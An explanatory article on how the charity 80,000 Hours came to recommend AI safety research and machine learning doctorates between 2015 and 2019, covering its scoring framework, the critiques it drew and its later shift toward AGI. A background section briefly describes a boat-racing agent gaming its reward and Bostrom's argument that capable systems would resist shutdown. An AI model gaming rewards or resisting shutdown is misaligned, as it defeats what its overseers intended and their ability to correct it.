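# Effective altruist career advice and the route into AI safety research, 2015 to 2019

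## What was 80,000 Hours, and what was AI safety research when it began advising on it?

80,000 Hours is a British charity that researches which careers do the most good and gives free advice on how to enter them. Between 2015 and 2019 it told people with strong quantitative skills that research on the safety of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) was among the best uses of a career, and that a doctorate in machine learning was the way in for many of them. The field had spent less than $2 million in 2014.

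The charity grew out of effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to work out how to help others the most. At first the movement was mostly about donations. Giving What We Can, which the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord helped launch in 2009, asked people to pledge 10% of their income to effective charities. Ord argued that some charities do a thousand times as much good per pound as others. Benjamin Todd, an Oxford student, signed the pledge about a week after hearing this argument. He reasoned that if charities differ that much, careers presumably do too.

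In an oral history that 80,000 Hours recorded in 2022, Todd recalled writing a talk on the subject with the philosopher William MacAskill. They first gave it in February 2011 to 20 or 25 people, perhaps six of whom changed their careers completely. That summer, several people from the audience joined MacAskill to start an organisation called High Impact Careers. Todd hated the name, and that autumn they chose 80,000 Hours instead, which is roughly the number of hours in a career.

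### Earning to give, and the retreat from it

The charity became known for promoting earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the income. MacAskill set out the case at the public launch that November, in the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Banking as an ethical career* (2011). He argued that a banker could earn over £6 million in a lifetime, and that half of that would pay for several charity workers. If the banker had taken a charity job instead, most of the benefit would have happened anyway because someone else would have filled the post, but the donations would not have been made. A banker would also have much more freedom than a charity worker to support whichever cause is best.

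One reader replied that the same reasoning would also recommend a career as a hit man. MacAskill answered that a hit man makes money by harming people, while any harm a banker does is a side effect. That answers the objection, but 80,000 Hours had also oversimplified the point that somebody else would fill the job, which EA writers call replaceability. In *Our mistakes*, staff conceded this and said they might have led some people to turn down jobs at high-impact organisations that they should have accepted. Replaceability also matters for the later advice on AI safety, because telling someone to work in the field only makes sense if that person would do noticeably more than the next candidate.

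The press liked the story about bankers, and people kept associating it with 80,000 Hours. At an EA conference in August 2014, staff found that many attendees thought of 80,000 Hours as the group that advocated earning to give, even though attendees were expected to know the organisation best. The following July, 80,000 Hours (2015) published a correction. Four team members had each estimated what share of altruistic graduates from good universities, open to any career, should aim to earn to give in the long term. Their estimates ranged from 10% to 20%.

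The main reason was that EA organisations reported being shorter of suitable people than of money, which the charity came to call a talent gap. Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, meant to spend billions of dollars over the coming decades and needed people who could spend it well. Another example was research on the responsible development of AI, which had been extremely obscure two years earlier and now had millions of dollars from donors such as Elon Musk. The post included a caution that the shortage of people might be temporary, since a field that small could start new projects and absorb far more money. Five months later, in December 2015, the charity published a career review recommending AI safety research.

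### Audience, staff and money

According to 80,000 Hours' *Annual Review* of December 2018, the charity aimed its work especially at talented graduates aged 20 to 35. Its website had 1.6 million unique visitors that year. In late 2014, the equivalent of two full-time staff ran both the online guide and the one-to-one coaching. The whole team had 9.3 full-time equivalents by the end of 2017 and 12.6 a year later.

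Spending grew in a similar way. 80,000 Hours' *Annual review December 2017* (2017) put the year's expected spending at about $770,000, and in 2018 the charity spent $1.4 million. It had spent only $3.2 million in total by then, so it spent roughly $1 million on everything before 2017, including its first advice on AI.

Early support came mostly from individuals. 80,000 Hours' *Our donors* also lists the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, which gave $50,000 to fund the charity's place in its programme for non-profits. Support later came from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a grantmaker funded mainly by Tuna and Moskovitz. Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended a first grant of $1,125,000, equal to more than half of the charity's income in the first eleven months of that year.

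Open Philanthropy had tied its renewal offer to the smallest of three amounts, which turned out to be what other donors had given in 2017. The grant was therefore $510,000, half of the charity's fundraising target. The charity's staff had written in 2017 that they did not want to depend too heavily on one source, but the next award in Open Philanthropy's grants list, $4,795,803 for two years from 2019, made up most of the money the charity needed to expand.

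This was a modest expense for Open Philanthropy. *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019* (Karnofsky, 2019) reported well over $100 million of grants in 2018. Open Philanthropy had also made AI risk one of its focus areas, and it funded organisations where readers of the advice might end up working. There is nothing sinister in this, but because people who agree about a problem tend to fund one another, the foundation's support is weak evidence that outsiders had checked the advice and found it sound.

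### How the advice worked

The charity advised people to choose a problem before choosing a job. Its career guide (80,000 Hours, 2017) told readers to look for problems that are large in scale, neglected by others and possible to solve, and then to consider their own fit. Neglect matters because an extra person usually helps less with a problem that already has thousands of capable people working on it than with one that has twenty.

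80,000 Hours' *What should you look for in a job?* treats a role's impact as roughly how pressing the problem is multiplied by how large a contribution the job allows, whether through the work itself, donations or advocacy. It then uses two further factors to choose between roles.

- **Personal fit** is how likely a particular person is to excel in the job. It multiplies everything else, so somebody who is twice as good at a job has about twice the impact in it.
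- **Career capital** is whatever puts a person in a better position to have impact later: skills, connections, credentials, and savings to live on during a change of direction. It comes in a flexible kind, useful in many careers, and a narrow kind that speeds someone towards a particular one.

80,000 Hours' *Reasoning behind our framework* explains that the first version, from July 2013, compared careers in the abstract and included only role impact and career capital. The organisation added fit later, and staff admitted that they had said too little about it in the early years.

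Suppose Maya has just finished a mathematics degree and has two offers. One is a job at a trading firm, which would let her give away £40,000 a year. The other is a doctoral place that leads to research on a problem few people study. If the research groups in that field have money but cannot find good applicants, her work is worth more to them than her donations. If they have applicants but no money, trading may well be the better choice. If Maya would be a superb trader but a middling researcher, multiplying by her fit for each job can favour trading even when the field is short of people. Trading would also leave her with savings and a credential that many employers respect, while the doctorate would give her skills that are highly valued in a few places.

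The charity changed its mind, or at least its emphasis, about how to weigh that last difference. In the July 2015 post, it suggested consulting to graduates with no idea what to do in the long run, because the job builds flexible career capital. By December 2017, staff thought readers had taken this advice too far. They wrote that narrow career capital was usually more useful for someone already set on working in one of the charity's top problem areas. If a reader like Maya had settled on AI, she would have found the case for going straight to the doctorate much stronger in 2017 than in 2015.

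### Machine learning, and what people feared from it

Machine learning is the branch of AI in which programmers have a computer learn a task from examples instead of writing out the rules. They write a model containing adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a procedure that changes those numbers a little at a time until the model's outputs on a large set of examples come close to the right ones. A spam filter built this way uses parameters tuned by training on messages people marked as spam, rather than a list of forbidden words.

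Deep learning is machine learning with neural networks of many layers. Each layer takes in numbers, multiplies them by its parameters, adds up the results, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the output to the next layer. During training, a computer works out how a small change in each parameter would alter the final error, then adjusts them all slightly to reduce it. From about 2012, these networks were much better than older methods at recognising images. Because training sets the individual parameters, of which there may be millions, people can't tell what a network has learned just by reading them.

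In reinforcement learning, a program (the agent) learns from a numerical reward instead of from examples of right answers. It takes actions in an environment, and training makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. In early 2015 DeepMind, a London lab that Google had bought the year before, published a system that combined reinforcement learning with deep learning and learned to play dozens of Atari video games from the screen image and the score.

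A reward is only someone's attempt to write down what they want, so an agent can work properly and get very good at earning it without doing what they meant. OpenAI researchers met a harmless case in 2016, when they rewarded an agent for points in a boat-racing game. It learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly while the boat caught fire, and never finished the race.

People can switch off a boat in a game, but the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that they might not be able to switch off a much more capable system. He argued first that high intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal, so intelligence alone will not make a system adopt human values. Second, almost any final goal gives a capable system reasons to gather resources and to stop people from shutting it down, since it can achieve little once it is off. Together,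 these claims imply that a mistake in the goal that people could take their time correcting in a weak system might be impossible to correct in a strong one.

Many machine learning researchers were unconvinced. In 2015 Andrew Ng, then at the Chinese search company Baidu, compared the fear to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Much of the disagreement was about timing, and about whether engineers would fix such faults anyway as part of making their systems work. Technical AI safety research, the subject of the charity's advice, is research into how to make AI systems do what people intend, and is a separate occupation from policy work on AI.

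### The field around 2015

Little AI safety research was being done in 2014. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* estimates that two organisations did almost all of it that year and spent $1.75 million between them. They were the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed at Oxford, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California. (80,000 Hours alone would spend four-fifths of that sum in 2018.) Spending roughly doubled to $3.3 million in 2015, mostly because MIRI grew and a few researchers in industry began working on AI safety. In 2016 it reached perhaps $6.6 million, across more than 50 organisations. Many of the smaller projects began with grants from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit to which Musk had given $10 million.

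People in the field did not agree on what the research should look like. MIRI worked largely on the mathematics of idealised reasoning agents rather than on the systems that labs were training. Open Philanthropy gave it $500,000 in 2016 despite strong reservations. It was not convinced by MIRI's approach and had difficulty judging the technical quality of the work, according to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017). It still gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years in 2017. A 22-year-old choosing a degree would have found the research even harder to judge than a sympathetic funder did.

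Machine learning researchers began to supply an alternative in 2016. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*, the Center for Human-Compatible AI opened that year at the University of California, Berkeley, and safety work picked up at OpenAI, which was only months old. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a paper published the same year by researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI and two universities, restated the worry as a set of problems that someone trained in ordinary machine learning could start studying on existing systems. These included how to stop an agent from exploiting flaws in its reward or causing damage that the reward does not penalize.

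### Scientists and engineers

AI labs hire for two main research jobs, and the choice between them affects what a newcomer should study. A research scientist decides which questions to ask, designs experiments or proofs to answer them, and writes up the results. A research engineer writes and debugs the code for the experiments, gets it to run across many processors, and often rebuilds other people's published methods to see whether they work.

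For the boat, a scientist might ask whether an agent could learn its goal from people's judgements of its behaviour instead of from the game's score, and plan a test. An engineer would build the training system and then find out whether a disappointing result comes from a bad idea or a bug, such as a misplaced minus sign. In reinforcement learning, it can take weeks to tell the two apart. Many people do some of both jobs.

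A PhD, which takes three or four years in Britain and more often five or six in the United States, is mainly training for the scientist's role. The student learns under a supervisor to choose a question and see it through, and leaves with published papers. Labs generally looked for those papers when hiring scientists, so the degree was a qualification as well as training. For engineers it was closer to optional. A doctorate helps with reading the literature quickly and knowing which results to trust, but an employer can test an engineer's code directly, and a strong programmer who could reproduce a recent paper had already shown much of what the job required.

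## Why did AI safety research become one of its top-ranked careers?

80,000 Hours was advising people on how to enter AI safety research before it had investigated the problem itself. It assessed the problem over the next two years, then explicitly ranked careers.

At first, 80,000 Hours staff grouped AI with other global catastrophic risks. Their *Which cause is most effective?* scored causes from 1 to 5 and gave these risks a single entry, with 4 for importance, 2 for tractability and 5 for uncrowdedness. Research into priorities and the promotion of effective altruism both scored better. In April 2015, 80,000 Hours' *The four big challenges* gave biological threats, nuclear threats and runaway climate change as examples of catastrophic risks. It discussed AI mostly by reporting other people's opinions, saying that more and more people thought AI was the most important risk to work on and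 that Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates had all publicly supported the cause.

### A guide for people who had already decided

The charity 80,000 Hours published its first career review on AI safety research in December 2015, because many of the people it coached already wanted to do this research. In the review, *How to pursue a career in research to lower the risks from superintelligent machines*, staff wrote that they did not aim to assess the cause. For that they deferred to four sources: Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a popular introduction on the blog Wait But Why, an investigation by the charity evaluator GiveWell, and material from the Global Priorities Project.

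These four opinions were hardly independent. The Wait But Why introduction drew heavily on Bostrom's book. The Global Priorities Project was a joint venture of Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute and the Centre for Effective Altruism, 80,000 Hours' parent charity. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) came from the team that later became Open Philanthropy, though it did include facts an outsider could check, such as the annual budgets of MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute.

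For the practical advice, staff interviewed academics, the head of MIRI and managers at AI companies. They divided the work into technical research, forecasting, and "strategic research" on questions such as how governments should respond to AI. The work was therefore open to economists, philosophers and historians as well as computer scientists and mathematicians, and they could do it in companies, universities or non-profits. A PhD was the natural next step, though some people could skip it.

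The conditions for personal fit were fairly demanding. A suitable person had to care a lot about the issues and enjoy philosophical questions and research in general. For technical work, they also needed a realistic chance of doing well in a top-20 master's or PhD programme in computer science or mathematics.

80,000 Hours also warned of professional risk, because academics outside the field knew little about it and had little respect for it. Someone who left could probably find a good job in the technology industry. Organisations with strong academic ties reported a talent gap, though staff cautioned again that the gap might not last. This information was useful to readers who had already chosen AI but gave undecided readers little reason to choose it.

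### Scoring the problem

The charity soon made that case itself. Effective Altruism Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations* describes the charity's 2016 ranking of ten areas, in which AI came first and developing-world health last. On the charity's assumptions, AI was over a thousand times more promising than developing-world health. According to a text reprinted in Small Wars Journal's *80,000 Hours' List of The Most Pressing World Problems* (2026), the charity has ranked AI and catastrophic pandemics as its top issues since 2016.

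A factor of a thousand needs some explaining. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* starts from the good that one more dollar, or one more worker, would do, and splits it into three parts:

good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

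Scale is the good that would come from solving the whole problem. Solvability is the share of the problem that doubling the effort would solve. Neglectedness depends on how much effort already goes in, since an extra dollar is a bigger proportional increase for a small field than for a large one. Multiplying the three gives the good done per extra dollar, because the intermediate quantities cancel.

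Because problems differ so widely, staff scored each part on a logarithmic scale, where two extra points mean ten times as much. Adding the scores is therefore equivalent to multiplying the underlying numbers. Staff were reasonably confident about which of two problems ranked higher if their scores differed by four points or more, and considered a gap of three or less a close call.

In February 2017, 80,000 Hours changed its definitions of solvability and neglectedness. Solvability, previously a qualitative judgement, became the percentage of the problem that doubling resources would solve. Neglectedness now covered only money and work intended for the problem, because counting everything that might help by accident had proved impractical.

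Robert Wiblin, the charity's research director, applied this scheme in the 2017 problem profile on positively shaping AI. He put the chance of a serious catastrophe from machine intelligence within a century at between 1% and 10%. On the scale rubric, removing a 1% risk of extinction scores 14 points and removing a 10% risk scores 16, so AI's score of 15 corresponds to a risk of about 3%. Annual spending of about $10 million scored 8 out of 12 for neglectedness. Wiblin thought doubling the effort would reduce the risk by around 1%, which scored 4 out of 8 for solvability. The total was 27 out of 36.

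It helps to turn the score back into ordinary numbers. With about 100 people in the field, adding another 100 would remove 1% of a 3% risk, or 0.03 percentage points. Each newcomer's share would be 0.0003 percentage points, or three chances in a million of preventing a catastrophe. That is tiny for one career, but enormous if the catastrophe would kill everyone. (The conversion table in the framework gives the same answer, though staff advised against putting weight on absolute figures like this one.)

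The next table uses the same rubric to show what happens to the total under less favourable assumptions.

| Assumption | Scale | Neglectedness | Solvability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 15 | 8 | 4 | 27 |
| The risk is 1% | 14 | 8 | 4 | 26 |
| The risk is 0.1% | 12 | 8 | 4 | 24 |
| Doubling the effort removes 0.1% of the risk | 15 | 8 | 2 | 25 |
| The field already spends $100 million a year | 15 | 6 | 4 | 25 |
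| The risk is 0.1%, doubling removes 0.1% of it, and spending is $100 million | 12 | 6 | 2 | 20 |

Someone who puts the risk at a tenth of Wiblin's estimate would lower the score by only two points, and someone who puts it at a hundredth would lower it by four. Ordinary disagreement about how likely a catastrophe is therefore affects the ranking much less than moderate pessimism about all three inputs. The last row is seven points below the published score, a factor of about 3,000, which would eliminate a thousandfold lead over developing-world health.

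AI ranked above global health in 2016 mainly because it was more neglected. 80,000 Hours put annual spending on global health at about $300 billion, which earns no points for neglectedness on the rubric. AI's 8 points represent a ten-thousandfold advantage, which is larger than its whole lead over health in the ranking. AI therefore did not need to look better than health on scale and solvability combined. The estimate of risk matters more when AI is compared with another small field, such as work against engineered pandemics.

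Neglectedness was also the only input that anybody had measured, and even that figure depended on what staff chose to count. An engineer who makes a commercial AI system more reliable may be reducing the risk, but under the 2017 rules staff did not count that work as effort on the problem. Staff argued that if a lot of useful work happens by accident, doubling the deliberate work will solve less of what remains, so the estimate of solvability should be lower. That is correct, but it means adjusting the input that relied most on guesswork.

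The solvability rubric also has no score for research that makes matters worse, although Wiblin himself warned that it was easy to do more harm than good in AI strategy, for instance by encouraging an arms race. Nor does it have a score for research that achieves nothing. Its lowest score, 0, is for a problem where doubling the effort would solve 0.01% of it, so a sceptic who thought early safety research was useless could not express that opinion as a score.

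Staff at 80,000 Hours wrote that they did not believe the largest differences the results showed between problems were real. They also noted that a narrowly defined problem tends to score better than a broad one, so malaria looks more pressing than global health. The same effect probably raised AI risk's score relative to that of a broad area such as health in developing countries.

### From a top problem to a list of careers

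People who accepted a problem's high score still had to choose a job. Wiblin listed technical research, policy and strategy, support roles, advocacy and earning to give as ways to help. He argued for technical research on the grounds that the problem would eventually need a technical solution, few people could do the work, and the field had more money than researchers to spend it on. He also wrote that even at a research organisation, around half the staff do other jobs, such as management and accounting, and that people underrated these jobs.

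In 2017, 80,000 Hours drew up its first explicit list of priority paths, the careers it most wanted suitable readers to enter. It says it based the list partly on a survey of leaders in the EA community, about 30 of whom also estimated what hires were worth in donations. Staff also considered what was limiting progress on the charity's top problems and which careers they could most easily help people enter.

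It made sense for a small charity to ask where its help would go furthest, but the answer depended on the charity as well as the careers. A path could move up the list because staff knew people who could make introductions. Someone with different contacts might reasonably have ranked the same careers differently.

The list included some roles the charity had paid less attention to before, such as AI policy, AI strategy and expertise on China. But its work with individuals that year focused most on technical AI safety research, which staff considered the most urgent area they could contribute to.

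80,000 Hours published a list of ten priority career paths in 2018. AI policy and strategy came first and technical AI safety research second, followed by grantmaking and work at effective altruist organisations. The remaining six included operations management, research on biological risks, and quantitative trading in order to donate. Staff described all ten as extremely competitive. For everyone else, they named five broader categories of career that they said should contain at least one good option for almost any graduate.

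The article also turned the charity's rule of choosing a problem before a job into a procedure. Readers would pick two to four problems, find out what was holding back progress on each, look for careers that would help, and estimate the impact of those that suited them best. These steps led more or less directly to safety research for a mathematics graduate who accepted the charity's view of AI and its claim that researchers were scarce. A reader who rejected either could follow them and choose a different career.

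The charity then rebuilt its website around these conclusions. In April 2019 it released a "key ideas" page, which replaced the career guide as its main introduction. 80,000 Hours later acknowledged in *A new cause-general career planning process* that the page had emphasised specific problems and paths over general advice. When it later announced a new career guide, it described the key ideas series as more serious in tone and more focused on impact than the original guide.

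### The advice it had to take back

80,000 Hours corrected its advice on career capital in 2017, while its staff were drawing up the priority paths. Some of its most engaged readers were instead going into consulting, software engineering and technology start-ups. In the December 2017 review, 80,000 Hours said these were rarely the best early options for someone focused on its top problems, and that most such people should enter a priority path directly or perhaps go to graduate school.

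Staff called this a misunderstanding but accepted much of the blame. They had overemphasized flexibility and had listed consulting and tech entrepreneurship at the top of a page ranking careers. They changed that page, but the website's career quiz still rated both highly. They added that in some priority paths, an extra person now seemed worth considerably more than the same person a few years later, so more would be lost by spending a long time preparing.

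The correction was slow to reach readers. 80,000 Hours staff planned a clarifying article for January 2018 and a rewrite of the guide later that year. The full version of its 2018 review still listed the failure to update its writing on career capital among the organisation's mistakes.

The opposite advice didn't suit everyone either. In *My mistakes on the path to impact*, a member of the EA community regretted not building broad career capital or keeping their options open. They spent much of their degree on community building and donation decisions, and made few attempts to learn research or programming.

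### How good was the argument?

Much of the advice came from a small group. Wiblin named six people he had consulted for the profile: Bostrom, the donor Jaan Tallinn, Jan Leike of DeepMind, Miles Brundage of the Future of Humanity Institute, Nate Soares of MIRI, and Daniel Dewey, who looked for researchers and funding opportunities in the field. All six already worked on AI risk or paid others to do so. Wiblin also spoke to a leading professor of computer science and several other researchers, all unnamed.

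The charity itself did little research. Staff estimated that it took about 5% of their time in 2017, or roughly a third of one person's year across the team, although they found research hard to separate from writing.

The charity continued to work this way. In an EA Forum discussion, *Should 80,000 Hours be more transparent about how they rank*, it says that staff send major research to outside reviewers and regularly survey experts and "generalist advisors who share our values". Such advisors can help the charity decide how best to pursue those values, but they are less helpful for finding out whether AI is dangerous, because people who already worry about it are more likely to be among them. *Thoughts on 80,000 Hours' research* argues that the charity was also less likely to hear about good jobs outside the EA community, because its knowledge grew outward from that community.

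Even people close to the circle did not all agree on how to rank the problems. In *Best problems to work on?*, a response to the charity's table of problems, Future of Humanity Institute researcher Anders Sandberg put nuclear war first among risks to humanity's survival, biotechnology second and AI third. He added that AI might still come first for a group like his own, which could do something about its neglect. This matters for career advice because the best problem for a specialist is not always the most urgent one for everybody.

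Timing was harder to establish by surveying researchers. Wiblin pointed to a survey of the 100 most-cited living computer science researchers, in which more than half of respondents gave at least a 50% chance that machines would be able to do most human professions by 2050. Only 29 of the 100 replied, and those who found the question interesting may have been more likely to do so.

He thought there was perhaps a 10% chance of human-level AI within 10 to 20 years, and argued that this was enough to justify starting work without a precise date. Starting early could still help if it took 50 years, because the solution might need a series of insights that could only come one after another. He gave the most attention to the objection that future AI might use such different methods that current research would be obsolete. He replied that early work would at least build a community and institutions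 able to respond later.

The charity's readiness to take short timelines seriously now looks justified. In its current career guide, *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, 80,000 Hours reports that AI has progressed even faster than it anticipated. Fast progress makes the problem more urgent, but whether a person who began research in 2017 reduced the risk still depends on the problem's solvability.

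Other critics objected to betting on speculative causes at all. *Why I'm skeptical about unproven causes*, an early EA Forum post that used MIRI as an example, argued that people have to estimate the value of such causes using common sense, which has a bad record at this. The post favored charities with clear near-term benefits. Sadoff, in *Artificial Intelligence as an Effective Altruism Cause Area* (2020), complained that the charity gave no source or explanation for a risk of up to 10%, and contrasted that risk with the certain deaths from tuberculosis.

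Wiblin had told doubters that nobody needs to be sure their house will burn down before buying fire insurance. The comparison supports acting on a small probability, but insurers know roughly how often houses burn, and a policy pays out if one does. Nobody had comparable figures for AI, or a guarantee that more research would help. So Sadoff was right to ask where the 10% came from, although AI would still have scored highly with a much lower figure. The claim that doubling the effort would remove 1% of the risk was no better supported and deserved at least as much attention.

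The scoring method could not itself support a solvability score for AI. *Understanding and evaluating EA's cause prioritisation* argues that rating a cause this way often differs little or not at all from estimating the cost-effectiveness of particular projects within it. If so, defending the score requires explaining which research would work and why, which few people could do in 2017.

One contributor to 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous contributors answer* complained that the community had come to see only about ten careers as legitimate, when there were dozens in which a person could make a huge difference. In 2017, 80,000 Hours staff had already noticed that readers gave too much weight to the specific jobs it suggested and too little to personal fit, and they worried about pushing people towards overly competitive options such as AI safety research.

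The published advice was broader than its reputation. Only two of the ten paths published in 2018 were explicitly about AI. In a later post on careers beyond the priority paths, 80,000 Hours suggested that information security might be just as promising for many people, but said it had not investigated the field much. The charity had not ruled out other careers, but readers pay more attention to a numbered list than to the qualifications around it, as staff had already found with consulting.

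### The turn to AI in 2025

On 20 March 2025 the charity went much further. Niel Bowerman (2025) announced in *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI* that it would put its proactive effort into helping people work on the transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most kinds of intellectual work. It would keep its existing material on other subjects online. Staff thought it plausible that companies would build AGI by 2030. Bowerman had planned a career in climate policy before the arguments about AI changed his mind, and Wiblin had used him as an example in the 2017 profile.

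80,000 Hours changed its list of problems to match the new strategy. In June, its *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025) added AI-enabled power grabs near the top and removed the "meta" problems, which had included work such as building effective altruism. One critic took the new strategy to mean that the charity thought it had finished comparing causes. Arden Koehler, of 80,000 Hours, replied that people and organisations trying to do good have always needed some intermediate outcome to aim at. That explains why an organisation might specialise, but readers who are undecided between causes still have less reason to treat 80,000 Hours as a neutral guide.

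Benjamin Todd defends the charity's long-term record in *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem*, adapted from the fifth chapter of his 2026 book. He points out that the charity recommended work on pandemics long before COVID-19 and on AI long before ChatGPT.

The estimates behind the 2017 score have changed considerably since then. In a 2022 profile, *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, the charity put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI within a century at around 10%, though it noted that some experts put it as low as 0.5% and others above 50%. In its current guide, it estimates that about 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control. On the old rubric, the higher risk raises scale from 15 to 16, and the larger workforce lowers neglectedness from 8 to 6. If solvability stays at 4, the total is 26, one point below the 2017 score. The charity also estimates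 that many other risks from AI have only tens of people working on them, and a field that small would score about 9 for neglectedness.

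## Why were people told to get a PhD in machine learning?

Readers who accepted the case for AI safety research still needed to get hired. The labs wanted people who could already do machine learning research, and a PhD was the usual way to learn how. The degree also led to other useful or well-paid work for anyone who later changed their mind about safety.

The advice went against a common opinion among effective altruists. In *Deliberate Grad School* (2015), the mathematician Andrew Critch wrote that his friends in the movement often called graduate school a waste of time and thought people should teach themselves whatever they needed. He agreed that graduate school would not make anyone do good, but he thought a self-driven person in a flexible programme could use it to acquire the right skills and contacts, perhaps faster than by most other routes.

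### Expertise first, safety later

In August 2016, 80,000 Hours published *AI safety syllabus*, a study plan by Jan Leike, who did his PhD in machine learning at the Australian National University. Leike (2016) told undergraduates in mathematics and computer science what to read and how to plan their degrees. His list included statistics, deep learning, game theory and some philosophy, and he recommended hard mathematical courses over easier applied ones. He called a PhD "usually a prerequisite for someone to hire you as a researcher".

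Leike advised students to become competent in machine learning, statistics or a related discipline first, and to turn to safety once they felt comfortable, for instance in the last one or two years of the PhD. He gave similar advice about undergraduate theses. He suggested that students choose a supervisor who has time for them and work on a topic the supervisor finds interesting, because a beginner who pursues their own idea usually gets little supervision.

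He also described the Google AI residency, a year of deep learning research open to people with any science or engineering degree. It was more prestigious than a master's degree, but he thought most applicants had a better chance of getting into a top graduate school than into the residency.

By March 2018 Leike was on DeepMind's safety team, and he explained his reasoning to Robert Wiblin in 80,000 Hours' *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher* (2018). He said his team cared about the skills a PhD usually gives people, such as having ideas, reading the literature critically, and carrying a project through to a paper, rather than the degree itself. In his experience, people who tried to become independent safety researchers early on tended not to be very successful, and he more often saw people rush into safety than spend too long on their skills.

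His team wanted to hire more people with a machine learning PhD or equivalent experience and could not find enough who were also excited about safety. Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, had described much the same shortage the previous July in 80,000 Hours' *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*. OpenAI did not lower its technical bar for applicants who wanted to work on safety. Amodei thought plenty of people in AI cared about safety and that very strong machine learning talent was the limiting factor. His own PhD was in another field, but he saw no particular reason for a young student who wanted to do machine learning to do the same.

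Leike and Amodei knew who their labs would hire, so this is good evidence that the degree helped people get in. It is weaker evidence that five years of graduate school was the best choice for a given reader, since they mostly worked with people whom the training had helped. Leike also told 80,000 Hours that anyone who can already do machine learning research has all the skills needed for safety research. If so, persuading existing PhDs to switch would have filled his vacancies years sooner than sending undergraduates to graduate school.

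### What else the degree was good for

Richard Batty set out the general case in *Machine Learning PhDs*, which the charity 80,000 Hours published in June 2017 and labelled a "shallow investigation". He talked to several people who had done or were doing the degree, including research scientists at DeepMind and students in top departments, and drew heavily on a computer science professor's online guide to PhDs.

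His first reason was that machine learning was perhaps the most important technology of the next decade and that relatively few people understood it. Since AI was the charity's highest-scoring problem, he expected safety research or AI policy to be the best option for most people with the degree. In policy, a PhD gives someone the technical background to understand AI systems and makes others in the field take them more seriously. He thought an economics PhD might suit readers who were more interested in policy or who disliked programming.

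Graduates could also apply machine learning to other problems. Batty's main example was sepsis, which was involved in 20–30% of hospital deaths in the United States. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University had built a system that could identify patients at high risk of septic shock hours before standard screening could. He also mentioned finding poor villages in satellite images so that charities could send them cash, and predicting which plant proteins would make good substitutes for meat.

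Then there was the money. Batty gave these figures for the total pay of machine learning engineers in June 2017:

| Percentile | Total compensation |
|---|---|
| 90th | $240,000 |
| 75th | $192,000 |
| 50th | $150,000 |
| 25th | $117,000 |

He recommended earning to give only as a temporary or backup option, because he thought the other uses of the degree would probably do more good. When 80,000 Hours asked Leike what people could do if they failed to find a safety job, he said companies were keen to offer a lot of money to anyone with a machine learning PhD.

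The salaries are a better reason to learn machine learning than to get a doctorate. They include jobs that need only a bachelor's or master's degree, and Batty himself wrote that outside pure research a PhD brought no advantage in industry and probably wasn't worth the time. Someone who could have earned the median salary straight away would give up $750,000 in gross pay over five years, minus whatever the university paid them. Still, a reader who was unsure about AI safety could start the degree knowing that, unlike most doctoral students, they would probably have a comfortable job to fall back on if they failed.

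### Getting in

Admission depended almost entirely on showing that you could do good research. Batty told applicants to aim for one or two publications before finishing their master's degree. They needed at least a completed paper, even an unpublished one, which he thought was worth delaying graduation for.

Letters of recommendation came next. The best were from active researchers the admissions committee knew, and described the applicant's promise in research rather than their performance in class. Applicants also needed a personal statement about their research and, unless they planned purely theoretical work, proof that they could program.

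Grades mattered much less. Batty suggested a grade-point average of about 3.6 from an American university, or a first or high upper second from a British one. Above 3.6, he said, more research experience helped more than better marks. On the GRE, the standard American graduate entrance test, he suggested the 90th percentile overall and the 95th on the quantitative section. Applicants needed at least probability and statistics, multivariable calculus and linear algebra.

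The choice of adviser could decide whether a PhD succeeded or failed. Batty told applicants to look for a research group that regularly published at the top conferences, and then to ask its current students whether they were happy. Famous professors have money and connections but are often too busy to comment on a student's work, so a junior professor may be the better choice. He also warned applicants to check whether the adviser was about to move, since losing an adviser in the middle of a PhD can be catastrophic. For people planning to work on AI safety, it helped to be at a university with a safety research group.

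He noted that programmes in reinforcement learning might be easier to get into than those in deep learning, because deep learning was so fashionable, and that a student could combine the two once there.

### Finding out whether research suits you

Batty listed ways to test this, starting with the quickest:

1. Talk to a few people who are doing the degree.
2. Take an online machine learning course.
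3. Enter online competitions.
4. Work through further courses and textbooks.
5. Read research papers and try to reproduce their results.
6. Do a summer research internship.
7. Do a master's degree with research projects in it.

The order is sensible because a person who hates the online course loses a few weeks instead of a few years. But the early steps don't test the abilities a researcher needs most. A course has right answers and regular feedback, while a doctoral student may spend several years on one narrow topic with little of either. Leike similarly said that undergraduate degrees select for people who can quickly understand and remember what others have already worked out.

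Leike and Amodei disagreed about the fifth step. Amodei advised people moving into machine learning to implement as many published models as they could, until they developed a knack for it. Leike told 80,000 Hours that he would put more weight on other signs, such as whether someone thinks about unanswered questions in their spare time and explains new ideas clearly. At DeepMind, research engineers did much of the implementation anyway.

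Both tests are worth trying for someone choosing between the two jobs. A person who reproduces a paper can check their results against the published ones. An obsession with puzzles is harder to check, and many people who enjoy puzzles would not enjoy research. Leike's more practical suggestion was to do a research project with a supervisor and see how it goes.

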